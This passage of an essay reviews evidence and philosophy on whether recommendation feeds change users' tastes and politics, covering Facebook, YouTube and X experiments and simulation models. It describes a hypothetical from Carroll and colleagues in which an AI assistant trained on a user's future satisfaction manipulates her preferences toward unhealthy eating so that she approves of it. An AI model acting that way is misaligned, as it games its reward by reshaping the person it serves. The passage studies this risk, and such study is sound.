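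Political posts make up only about 7% of what the median American user sees on Facebook. Cutting like-minded sources by a third therefore mostly changed posts that weren't about politics. The result is good evidence that this remedy doesn't work on Facebook, but weaker evidence that a feed full of politics would have no effect.

### Slanted menus on an imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In their first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next one from a menu of four, watching up to five videos in total. A balanced menu had two videos that agreed with the one just watched and two that disagreed, while a slanted menu had three that agreed and one that disagreed. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total, who watched for an average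 of 23 minutes.

The slanted menu changed what people watched. It raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. If people had chosen at random, the different menu alone would have changed the share by about 12 points. Liberals and conservatives preferred their own side by only 4 or 5 points more than chance. This counts against the claim that audiences just seek out what they already want, because the menu mattered here at least as much as the viewers' leanings.

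It had much less effect on what they thought. Liu and colleagues measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and nearly all the differences between the two menus were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted menu moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. The first three experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, depending on the experiment. They also found effects of the opening video on moderates that were two or even three times that size, which suggests the measurements were sensitive enough.

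The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage, which either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The type of sequence made no detectable difference.

The slanted menus also affected how long some participants watched. In the first experiment, moderates who began with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less when the menus were slanted than when they were balanced. Liu and colleagues suspect that the participants classed as moderates were actually somewhat liberal and disliked being offered three more conservative videos. In the third experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when the menus were slanted. A system trained on watch time would learn from both reactions to show these viewers more liberal videos, without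 having to change the viewers themselves.

None of the menus used participants' viewing history from outside the experiment. Liu and colleagues tested whether a slanted selection changes people within half an hour, not whether a feed can change someone after a year of adapting to what they watch.

### Two experiments on X

The results from X, formerly Twitter, fit the sceptics' view less well. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked people's feeds without the company's help. (*Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.) The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent each batch of posts to a language model. The model checked every political post for eight features, such as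 hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

After three days with an unaltered feed, some participants spent a week with the hostile posts moved far down their feed. In a parallel experiment, others saw extra hostile posts. People rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder than theirs.

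The two-point shifts took only a week, and Piccardi and colleagues calculate that two points equals about three years of change in American society. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so the true effects could be very small.

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that people notice and resist changes to their feeds. A reactive user has to see a change to cut back in response, but 74% of participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the extension having any impact on their experience on X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made.

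But the experiment also gives the sceptics some support. It measured engagement as well as viewers' feelings, and the extra hostility produced no significant increase in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. If making people angrier at their opponents doesn't increase engagement, then training a feed for engagement won't reward it for doing so. However, ten days is too short to rule out a later increase, and the experiment could have missed a small one.

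*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm that X was using in the summer of 2023, whereas Piccardi and colleagues chose for themselves which posts to move. X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds, regardless of their previous choice, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

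Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. An index of all the questions about policies and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations among former users of the chronological feed. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

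Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Researchers who only switched the algorithm off, as Guess and colleagues did on Meta's platforms, would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some began following them. By the end of the study, 11.7% of users who were switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Users who return to the chronological feed still see posts from the accounts they began following, because that feed shows posts from whoever they follow.

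But the two groups may differ in other ways. People who had chosen a chronological feed may care more about control, or react differently to what they see. Gauthier and colleagues still found the result after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that they can't adjust for personality.

Neither switch affected party allegiance or affective polarisation, so the sceptics seem to be right that some attitudes are hard to change, at least in seven weeks. The effect on current issues seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. That fits the idea that people mostly accept messages they were already inclined to accept, but not the stronger claim that feeds don't change people's views.

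Gauthier and colleagues measured the effects of X's algorithm, but their results don't show that it had learned to make people more conservative because conservatives click more. The effects could be a by-product of promoting popular posts or of choices by the company. Posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, on average, as those on the chronological feed.

### What the trials compared

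Critics of the null results argue that most of these trials compared one feed with another, when the worry is about the difference between having a feed and not having one. Write π for the ordinary feed, π′ for the altered one and, as before, $u_T^0$ for the person's preferences (or here, attitudes) without either. A trial measures

$$u_T^{\pi} - u_T^{\pi'} = (u_T^{\pi} - u_T^{0}) - (u_T^{\pi'} - u_T^{0})$$

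which is the induced shift from one feed minus the induced shift from the other. If both feeds have moved people by the same amount, the trial gives zero, however large that amount is.

This could easily happen with people who have used a platform for years. Suppose Ruth's feed introduced her to pranks in January and she followed six prank channels. If a researcher moves her to a chronological feed in June, she will still see pranks, because those channels are still posting. In Stars and Stripes, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, made this objection to the 2020 experiment. She argued that by that autumn thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would have flooded their feeds under either system. If she was right, we would expect the asymmetry seen on X.

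For part of the trial, Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes.

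Experiments that pay people to leave a platform altogether come closer to measuring $u_T^0$. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook also cuts people off from their friends, groups and news there, so these results can't isolate the effect of ranking.

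Trials on individual users also cannot measure any effect that algorithms have on what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the possibility that algorithms change what people post by rewarding some kinds of content over others. If creators have learned to make angrier videos because the algorithm promotes them, a user with a chronological feed sees those angrier videos too.

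Sceptics can partly answer the point about years of earlier use. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results varied with how long ago people had joined Facebook, though such variation might be expected if the effects built up over time. But they say their design can't capture cumulative effects, and call for longer experiments and experiments on new users.

### From politics to tastes

All of these trials measured political attitudes, while Ruth's problem is a taste for pranks. Political views are probably harder to change, because people defend them in arguments, build friendships around them, and hear about politics from many sources besides the feed. Hardly anyone is as attached to ten-minute gardening clips. Liu and colleagues suggest that opinions on less prominent issues may be easier to change, and on X, views on current events shifted while party allegiance did not. If the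 pattern extends to entertainment, null results on party feeling are a poor guide to how easily a feed could change what someone likes to watch.

The trials did record some behaviour that resembles taste. Following an account is a choice about what to see in future, so the new follows on X look like a change in revealed preference. But they are ambiguous in the same way as Ruth's viewing log. The algorithm may have given people a new liking for conservative activists, or it may have introduced them to accounts they would have enjoyed all along. The survey answers also shifted, which makes discovery alone a less likely explanation, but they can't show how many of the new follows came from discovery.

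### How much slow drift the trials could have missed

The longest of these trials lasted three months, but the changes people worry about would take years. A researcher on the X experiment told PsyPost (2026) that its effects were small by the usual conventions but had appeared after just seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* reports that changing the ranking for a month and a half in the Meta experiments altered affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a long-run national increase of 1.1. If a feed added 0.03 every month and a half and none of it wore off, it would account for the whole national increase in just over four and a half years. The institute concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially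 to polarisation, though it thinks there are other reasons to doubt that it has.

Persuasion usually does wear off, and a small amount of fading makes a big difference. Suppose the feed adds a shift *d* in each period, and a fraction *f* of the accumulated shift fades before the next. After *n* periods, the total is

$$S_n = d\,\frac{1-(1-f)^n}{f}$$

which can never exceed *d*/*f*. The table uses *d* = 0.03 and periods of a month and a half, so there are eight in a year.

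| Share that fades each period | Total shift after 1 year | Total shift after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

(Totals are in standard deviations.)

The true value of *d* may be zero, since 0.03 is roughly the largest effect that the Meta experiments could not rule out. But if *d* is near 0.03, the outcome depends mostly on how quickly the shifts fade. A trial of a few weeks can't measure that well, because all four rows show the same 0.03 at the end of the first period.

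The two X experiments suggest different answers about whether a feed's effects fade. Piccardi and colleagues asked people about their emotions while they were scrolling, and found that those who saw more hostile posts were about five points angrier on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. But the follows that Gauthier and colleagues recorded keep supplying similar posts until the user unfollows the account. Moods may well fade within hours while follows last for years. A feed could therefore change people slowly even if each post has only a brief effect, as long as the posts keep coming.

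Larger trials alone are unlikely to settle how much personalised feeds change people. To detect an effect half as large, researchers need about four times as many people. Liu and colleagues already struggled to find enough participants, and they think that effects smaller than those they could detect may never be identifiable under controlled conditions. Following the same people for longer would help more, because a change that accumulates gets easier to detect each year.

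## The view that what matters is whether viewers endorse the change

A trial could show that feeds greatly change people's tastes without showing that the change is bad. Teachers, therapists and novelists change what people want, and many people thank them for it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that some institutions deliberately try to change what people want. Aristotle thought moral education should shape desire through habit, and public health workers try to make people want cigarettes less.

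On a third view, what matters is whether the viewer approves of both the new preference and how it came about. Ashton and Franklin defend a version of this for recommenders, because some users like the shifts that content produces in them. Suppose the same feed gives Ruth and her neighbour a taste for pranks. The neighbour is delighted, but Ruth wishes she still spent her evenings gardening. Their viewing logs and the shifts in their preferences could still be identical.

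### Preferences about preferences

This view builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. He argued in 1971 that the ability to want different desires sets people apart from other animals, and he called these wants second-order desires. One of his examples is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. When he takes the drug, he gets what he craves, but he would say he acted against his own will.

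Ashton and Franklin use the broader term "meta-preferences" and sort them into four kinds. With examples for Ruth, their table looks like this:

| | Ruth likes it | Ruth dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| She likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure: she enjoys gardening clips and is glad she does | Righteous hatred: she can't stand cruel pranks and is glad she can't |
| She dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure: she enjoys silly pranks and wishes she didn't | Guilty hatred: she hates exercise and wishes she didn't |

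Watch time is evidence about which column a clip belongs in, but says very little about the row.

People also have preferences about what they will like in future, which Ashton and Franklin call conative preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A guilty pleasure is different, because someone can have one without wanting to lose it. A system can go against a conative preference by changing someone's tastes in a way they don't want, or by keeping their tastes the same when they want them to change. If Ruth hopes to develop a taste for opera, a feed that shows her only roses doesn't help her, but a study that looked only for changes in taste would miss this because her tastes stay the same.

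Finally, people have preferences about how their preferences change, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. Ruth might be happy for a good course to teach her to love opera, but not for a feed to do it by playing arias whenever it detects that she is lonely. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes a similar point about nudges in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022). A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by listing the healthier dishes first on a menu. A diner who wants to direct her own life may be glad that she ate the salad and still object to the nudge. Pettigrew therefore argues that we have to ask whether she is glad that someone nudged her, as well as whether she is glad of her choice.

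A recommender could respect all these preferences by asking first. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. But an item's effect on a particular viewer is much harder to predict than its content is to describe. A taste for pranks might also take thirty clips to develop. Ruth could agree to watch each clip, since none would change her much, without ever agreeing to acquire the taste.

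### Authenticity and feeds

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies Frankfurt's idea to social media feeds by asking whether they help people be authentic. He focuses on two parts of authenticity. The first, "volitional alignment", means acting on desires one endorses. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, but deep down wants to paint, lacks it. The second is self-understanding, which the lawyer needs because she can't follow her deeper desires until she knows what they are.

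Brown argues that current feeds work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour. If he stops on a video for twelve seconds, the feed records the same thing whether he enjoyed it, hated it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or had stopped watching to listen to his spouse.

He also cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set screen-time limits on their phones that they couldn't easily override. Although they weren't paid to, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. So most participants had been using their phones more than they wanted to. But the experiment doesn't show that the apps had created the urge to use them, and it measured how much time people spent on their phones rather than what they liked.

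Brown thinks feeds can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". House could hardly have asked for this in advance, because she didn't yet know what she was looking for. If systems could only move people in directions they had already requested, people would miss discoveries like hers.

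The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about one's own mind. His example is a wristband that infers emotions from tone of voice. It would be strange to announce that you are angry just because the band indicated it, and Doyle thinks that people who defer to such devices give up responsibility for making up their own minds. Brown replies that House didn't defer to anything, because her recommendations only led her to a question, which she answered herself. This seems right about House, but many people scroll with little attention and never consider the question.

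Brown is more concerned that users will guess wrongly about why they are shown certain content. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. But the posts may have appeared because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Farah might wholeheartedly endorse the change in her life, but her endorsement would rest on a false belief. Brown wants feeds to show what makes "similar users" similar, so that people like Farah can judge how much they can infer about themselves from a recommendation. He also wants users to have more control, though he admits that this could get in the way of self-discovery. If House had chosen everything herself, she would probably never have heard the playlist.

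### When the viewer's standards change too

Better information would help Farah but not someone whose standards had changed along with her tastes. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. Its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging healthy habits. Alice ends up routinely eating badly, feels no guilt and approves of what the assistant did, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

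In the four-part table, fast food has moved from guilty pleasure to righteous pleasure. An engagement-trained feed could gain from making the same change, removing the guilt and leaving the pleasure, because viewers who feel guilty about a pleasure set time limits.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could aim to change users' meta-preferences, and say that nobody knows how easy this would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch, but it won't change your wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might. But Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, says that meta-preferences often change along with ordinary ones. He also asks why meta-preferences should have priority when the two conflict. Ruth, who likes pranks but wishes she didn't, could resolve her conflict either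 by giving up pranks or by ceasing to mind that she likes them.

People can come to approve of a change without anyone trying to persuade them. The philosopher Jon Elster called one kind of unintended change "adaptive preferences". His book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Ruth's feed stopped offering gardening clips, she might decide that she had never cared much for gardening. She would say so sincerely, and an hour's reflection might not change her answer.

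Researchers who study nudges have met the same problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew takes this to mean the judgment they would make with all the relevant evidence, as much time as they need and no irrational biases. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself objected that the test often gives the wrong answer when the nudge changes people's values. In Pettigrew's example, the government nudges a man who prefers to stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but the nudge still seems wrong. More evidence and more time wouldn't change his judgment, because he isn't making a mistake.

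Kanwal and Tran propose a condition for AI systems that faces the same difficulty. Write τ for everything that happens between the system and the person, and $\theta_T$ for the person's preferences at the end. They require

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where the left side measures how dissatisfied the final person is with what happened, and the right side is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Alice ends up with no dissatisfaction at all, so her assistant passes. Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this condition alone, however. They also limit how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, and they don't allow it to make people's factual errors worse.

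### Which self should judge

Relying instead on what the person wanted before the change can give bad results. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who begins using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot that served the preferences he started with would encourage those patterns.

Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if an assistant pushes him into writing, he will find that he hates it. Serving his original ambition would then mean making him keep writing against his present wishes. Parfit's point, as they summarise it, is that people always evaluate their lives from some particular time, so no one can settle the matter from a viewpoint outside time.

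Pettigrew describes an easier case, in which he wants to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock. He would rather not log on at all than spend thirty minutes there, but he knows that once he logs on, he will want the thirty. When he logs off, his original preference will return. Most of us side with that original preference, perhaps because the desire to stay longer lasts only for the short time he is logged on. A viewer who stays up until 2 a.m. because of cliffhangers, and regrets it every morning, is in much the same position.

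Lasting changes don't have this pattern. L. A. Paul calls experiences that alter a person's core values "transformative", with parenthood as a standard example, and argues that there is no rational basis for choosing them. Pettigrew thinks there can be one, and proposes taking a weighted average of the values that a person's past, present and future selves place on each outcome.

Suppose Ruth originally rates an evening of gardening clips at 6 and an evening of pranks at 4. After the feed has changed her, she still rates gardening at 6 but pranks at 10. If her original self has weight *w*, the average rating for pranks is

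$$4w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 6w$$

which is higher than 6 unless *w* is at least two-thirds. With equal weights, then, Ruth should let the feed change her. The calculation assumes that a 6 means the same to both Ruths, which may not be true. It also favours any system that can make her later self enthusiastic enough. We could give less weight to selves that are the product of manipulation, but we would first need some other way to identify manipulation.

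Carroll and colleagues have a name for situations where a person's possible selves disagree about what is best. Let Θ be the set of all cognitive states the system could bring about, and $V_\theta(\pi)$ the total rating that the person in state θ would give, on average, to what happens under policy π. The situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy π satisfies

$$V_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

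Ruth's situation is ambiguous because no policy is best according to every version of her. Her original self would choose gardening every night, and her later self would choose pranks. The situation is unambiguous for the viewer who becomes lonelier and so watches more of everything, because a system that makes the viewer lonelier fails by the standards of both selves.

Ambiguity becomes more common as systems become more persuasive, because Θ includes every state a system could produce. If a system could make Ruth want nothing but static, that alone would make her situation ambiguous.

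Acting only if the earlier and later selves agree would protect Alice. But Pettigrew argues that a before-and-after test still fails for nudges, and it can be far too cautious. In the example of Diana and her AI personal trainer, Diana doesn't want a nudge while she is tired, so the trainer would have to leave her on the couch.

Diana's ratings are identical to those of Bob, the conspiracy theorist, though most people would want the trainer to nudge her but wouldn't want the feed to nudge him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that any rule based only on the ratings will get at least one of the two cases wrong. They accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, and suggest letting people rate the changes in themselves as well as the system's actions. Those ratings could reflect people's preferences about how their own preferences change. Diana, for example, may have signed up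 for the trainer because she knew she would resist it.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also treats how a change comes about as important. It argues that when people give an AI system different moral judgements at different times, developers should take some of these changes into account and ignore others. A change that reflects careful deliberation has a stronger case for being taken into account than one that happened because the person overlooked some of the information.

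Another test is whether the person could still change her mind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying a preference that a system induced with helping someone pursue an informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable commitment. We can check much of this without deciding which Ruth is right. For instance, gardening clips should still be easy to find, and leaving the feed shouldn't be painful. Alice's assistant does badly on this test because it removed the worry that might have made her reconsider. But some good changes, such as becoming a parent, are hard to reverse, so being revisable can't be strictly necessary.

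The most defensible version of the view combines the viewer's approval with standards for how the change came about. Part of the appeal of relying on endorsement was that viewers judged the change for themselves, but under this version someone else has to decide which ways of changing them are acceptable.

### If there is no true preference to protect

A more radical objection is that Ruth never had a settled preference for the feed to change. Kanwal and Tran review decades of evidence that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive but not how many die, although the odds were the same. Preferences can also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

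Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose default health insurance is a cheap plan with limited cover. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. With a different default, she would be just as happy with that plan. It is hard to say which plan Mary "really" prefers. On this view, Ruth likes gardening on one feed and pranks on another, and neither is her true preference. Asking whether she endorses the change doesn't help, because the wording of the question will partly determine her answer.

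The evidence supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain, and that broad values last longer than momentary wants. Ruth may have no fixed opinion on roses versus pear trees, but still give the same answer however you ask whether she wants to spend every evening on her phone.

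People can also construct their preferences well or badly. Brown accepts that his lawyer may have had no desire to paint until a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law. But she still needs to understand what kind of work and company suit her, or she may talk herself into a life she would hate. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people gave more stable answers after researchers prompted them to consider trade-offs or other points of view. Stable answers don't prove that the process was good, though, since members of a cult can be very consistent.

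The best reply is to give up the idea of a hidden true preference and protect the conditions in which people form their preferences. Ruth needs accurate information, real alternatives and time to think. If she works out what she likes partly by using the feed, its influence matters more than it would if her tastes were already fixed. Mary's insurance default at least stays the same while she decides, whereas an adaptive generator could learn from Ruth's hesitation and show her a different clip the next evening.

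## What happens to simulated viewers

Researchers can simulate the same viewer over the same year with and without an adaptive generator, and measure the viewer's preferences directly. But the simulation's rule for how those preferences change often determines the result in advance. This was true of both the political feed that learned to polarise its users and the simulations that tested penalties on preference drift.

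### Early feedback loops

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses one of the simplest rules, in which a user's interest in an item rises each time she clicks on it and falls each time she sees it without clicking. Greater interest also makes the next click more likely. Nothing pulls her interest back towards where it began, so it moves to an extreme for any item the system keeps showing. This eventually happens even if the recommender picks items at random. A more accurate recommender usually makes it happen sooner, so the choice of recommender mostly affects the speed. The paper suggests constantly adding new items so that no single item comes up too often. But an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, so showing her a new prank video every evening could still push her interest in pranks to an extreme.

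In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose preferences stayed fixed. The users had a good idea of what they liked, but they also tended to choose whatever the recommender ranked highly. When the recommender retrained on those choices, similar users behaved more and more alike but didn't enjoy their choices more. An analyst who had only the logs could easily have mistaken this convergence for a change in preferences.

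### A generator and an audience that change together

Both of those systems choose from a catalogue. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a system that generates content instead. Its operator repeatedly retrains it on the outputs users pick, while the users' preferences drift towards what it generates.

The model tracks $p_t(x)$, the share of the generator's output at round *t* that consists of item *x*, and $w_t$, a list of numbers that represents the audience's preferences. An item can be a kind of clip, and each item has a list of features, $\varphi(x)$, of the same length as $w_t$. The item's value to the audience, $r_t(x)$, is again the sum of the entry-by-entry products of $w_t$ and $\varphi(x)$.

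In each round, users see *K* candidates and pick one. The chance of picking an item is proportional to $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$, so a larger τ means sharper choices. Then the generator and the audience both change:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

In the first equation, η is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' picks. The rest comes from $p_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed collection of reference data such as real videos. $H_t(x)$ measures how much more often users pick an item than its share of the output would suggest. With two candidates, it is

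$$H_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_t}\left[\frac{2e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{e^{\tau r_t(x)} + e^{\tau r_t(x')}}\right]$$

where $x'$ is the rival candidate. In the second equation, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the average of the features in the new output, and β is the fraction of the distance towards it that the audience's preferences move in one round. (The paper's version also caps the length of $w_t$ at one, but under this rule the cap never comes into play.)

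In this example, Ruth is the only viewer, and the generator makes only gardening clips, with features (1, 0), and prank clips, with features (0, 1). It starts with equal numbers of each. Ruth's preferences are (0.5, 0.4), so she slightly prefers gardening. The example uses τ = 2, *K* = 2 and β = 0.5, with no reference data, so η = 1.

In the first round, Ruth gets two gardening clips a quarter of the time, two prank clips a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. Given one of each, she picks gardening with probability $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0.8})$, or about 55%. Gardening therefore makes up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.525 of her picks, which becomes its share of the next round's output. Her preferences then move halfway towards (0.525, 0.475), to about (0.512, 0.438).

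| Round | Gardening's share of output | The same share if Ruth's tastes stayed fixed | Gardening's lead over pranks in Ruth's tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.550 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.574 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.928 | 0.733 | 0.730 |

For the first few rounds, gardening's share of the output grows more slowly than it would if Ruth's tastes were fixed. The generator is still making nearly as many prank clips as gardening clips, so adapting to its output weakens her preference between them. Once gardening clips outnumber pranks by a wider margin, adapting strengthens her preference for gardening. By round ten, gardening makes up 93% of the output, compared with 73% if her tastes were fixed.

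Here the loop exaggerates a preference that Ruth already had, but it can also reverse one. Suppose the generator starts with 30% gardening and everything else stays the same. After one round, gardening rises to 32%, because she still prefers it. But the feed is mostly pranks, and her tastes have moved towards it, so she now prefers pranks. By round six, gardening is down to about 5% of the output. If her tastes had stayed fixed, she would have kept picking gardening more often than its share, and it would eventually have come to dominate the output. Ruth's final preference therefore depends on the starting mix, which she did not choose.

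Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, the generator's mix can stay the same only if the audience values everything in it equally. Any item can end up as the only one the generator makes. If that happens and the audience's preferences match the item's features exactly, neither the output nor the preferences will change again. They also prove that a system that starts close enough to such a state will reach it, which they call "winner lock-in". The system has to start very close for this proof to apply. In Ruth's example, it guarantees lock-in on gardening only once gardening makes up about 99% of the output, although the table shows the system heading there from an even split.

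### What reference data protects

Suppose part of each round's training data is a fixed collection, half gardening and half pranks. If the collection makes up more than a third of the data, Ruth's example settles at an even split wherever it starts. If it makes up only a fifth, gardening climbs to about 83% and stays there.

Wei and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough reference data, the system has exactly one stable outcome and approaches it from any starting point. Their condition for "enough" is much stricter than necessary. If users' choices were as sharp as Ruth's, it would allow only about one training example in 30,000 to come from their picks.

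Viewers can lose their original tastes even when the system has a single stable outcome. Once it settles, the audience's preferences equal the average features of the generator's output, whatever those preferences were at the start. With the even split, the reference data keeps the clips varied, but Ruth ends up at (0.5, 0.5) and no longer leans towards gardening. In this model, whoever chooses the reference collection has a great deal of control over what the audience will come to like. Wei and colleagues treat reference data as a way to steer the system, and give a method for finding the cheapest collection that keeps chosen categories above a minimum share.

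The researchers also ran the loop with real generators. With an audience that preferred aeroplanes, an image generator went from about 10% aeroplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds of retraining on selected pictures. With an audience that preferred cats, it moved towards cats instead. When 90% of the training data came from a balanced reference set of real photographs, all ten categories stayed close to equal shares. With an audience that preferred sport and no reference data, over 90% of the news written by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was eventually about sport.

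The audience in these experiments was still a formula, and its preferences started out fixed entirely on the winning category. β was only 0.01, so the preferences could move at most 18% of the way to a new target in 20 rounds. The experiments are good evidence that users' picks can narrow a generator's output, but much weaker evidence about how the generator affects users.

The model also has only one audience. If Ruth shared a generator with a million prank fans, their picks would determine its output, which would then change her tastes. Wei and colleagues sketch a version with several groups of users but leave open whether the groups' preferences would converge.

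### Viewers played by language models

Several teams have replaced the formula for how preferences change with a language model that simulates the user. A prompt describes a person and lists options, and the model selects the one that person would choose. Changes in preferences now depend on how the model responds to the prompt, which is harder to inspect than a formula but matters just as much.

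*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 users of a short-video app, who read each video's title, tag and categories instead of watching it. One version of the prompt gave each user a motive, such as entertainment or escapism, and the other gave each user random scores on five personality traits. The variety of videos dropped sharply in the first few rounds of both versions. It then partly recovered among the users with motives but stayed low among those with personality scores. Whether the narrowing lasted therefore depended on how the researchers described the users, although with only 20 users, some of the difference could be chance.

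Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, tested the effect of the prompt. They gave 200 simulated users tastes based on real people's histories and ran the simulation twice, prompting the users to seek out items that didn't match their tastes in one run and to rely heavily on the recommender in the other. With film data, making users more adventurous could preserve more variety than switching to a different recommendation algorithm. When a simulation ranks algorithms by how much they narrow people's viewing, the ranking may therefore depend more on a few sentences in the prompt than on the algorithms.

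The largest of these studies is *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026). An "information cocoon" is a feed that keeps narrowing around what the user has already chosen. Despite their name, generative recommenders choose from existing content. They generate a short code one piece at a time, much as a chatbot generates a sentence, and then look up the item that has that code, so Ruth would still be getting clips from a catalogue.

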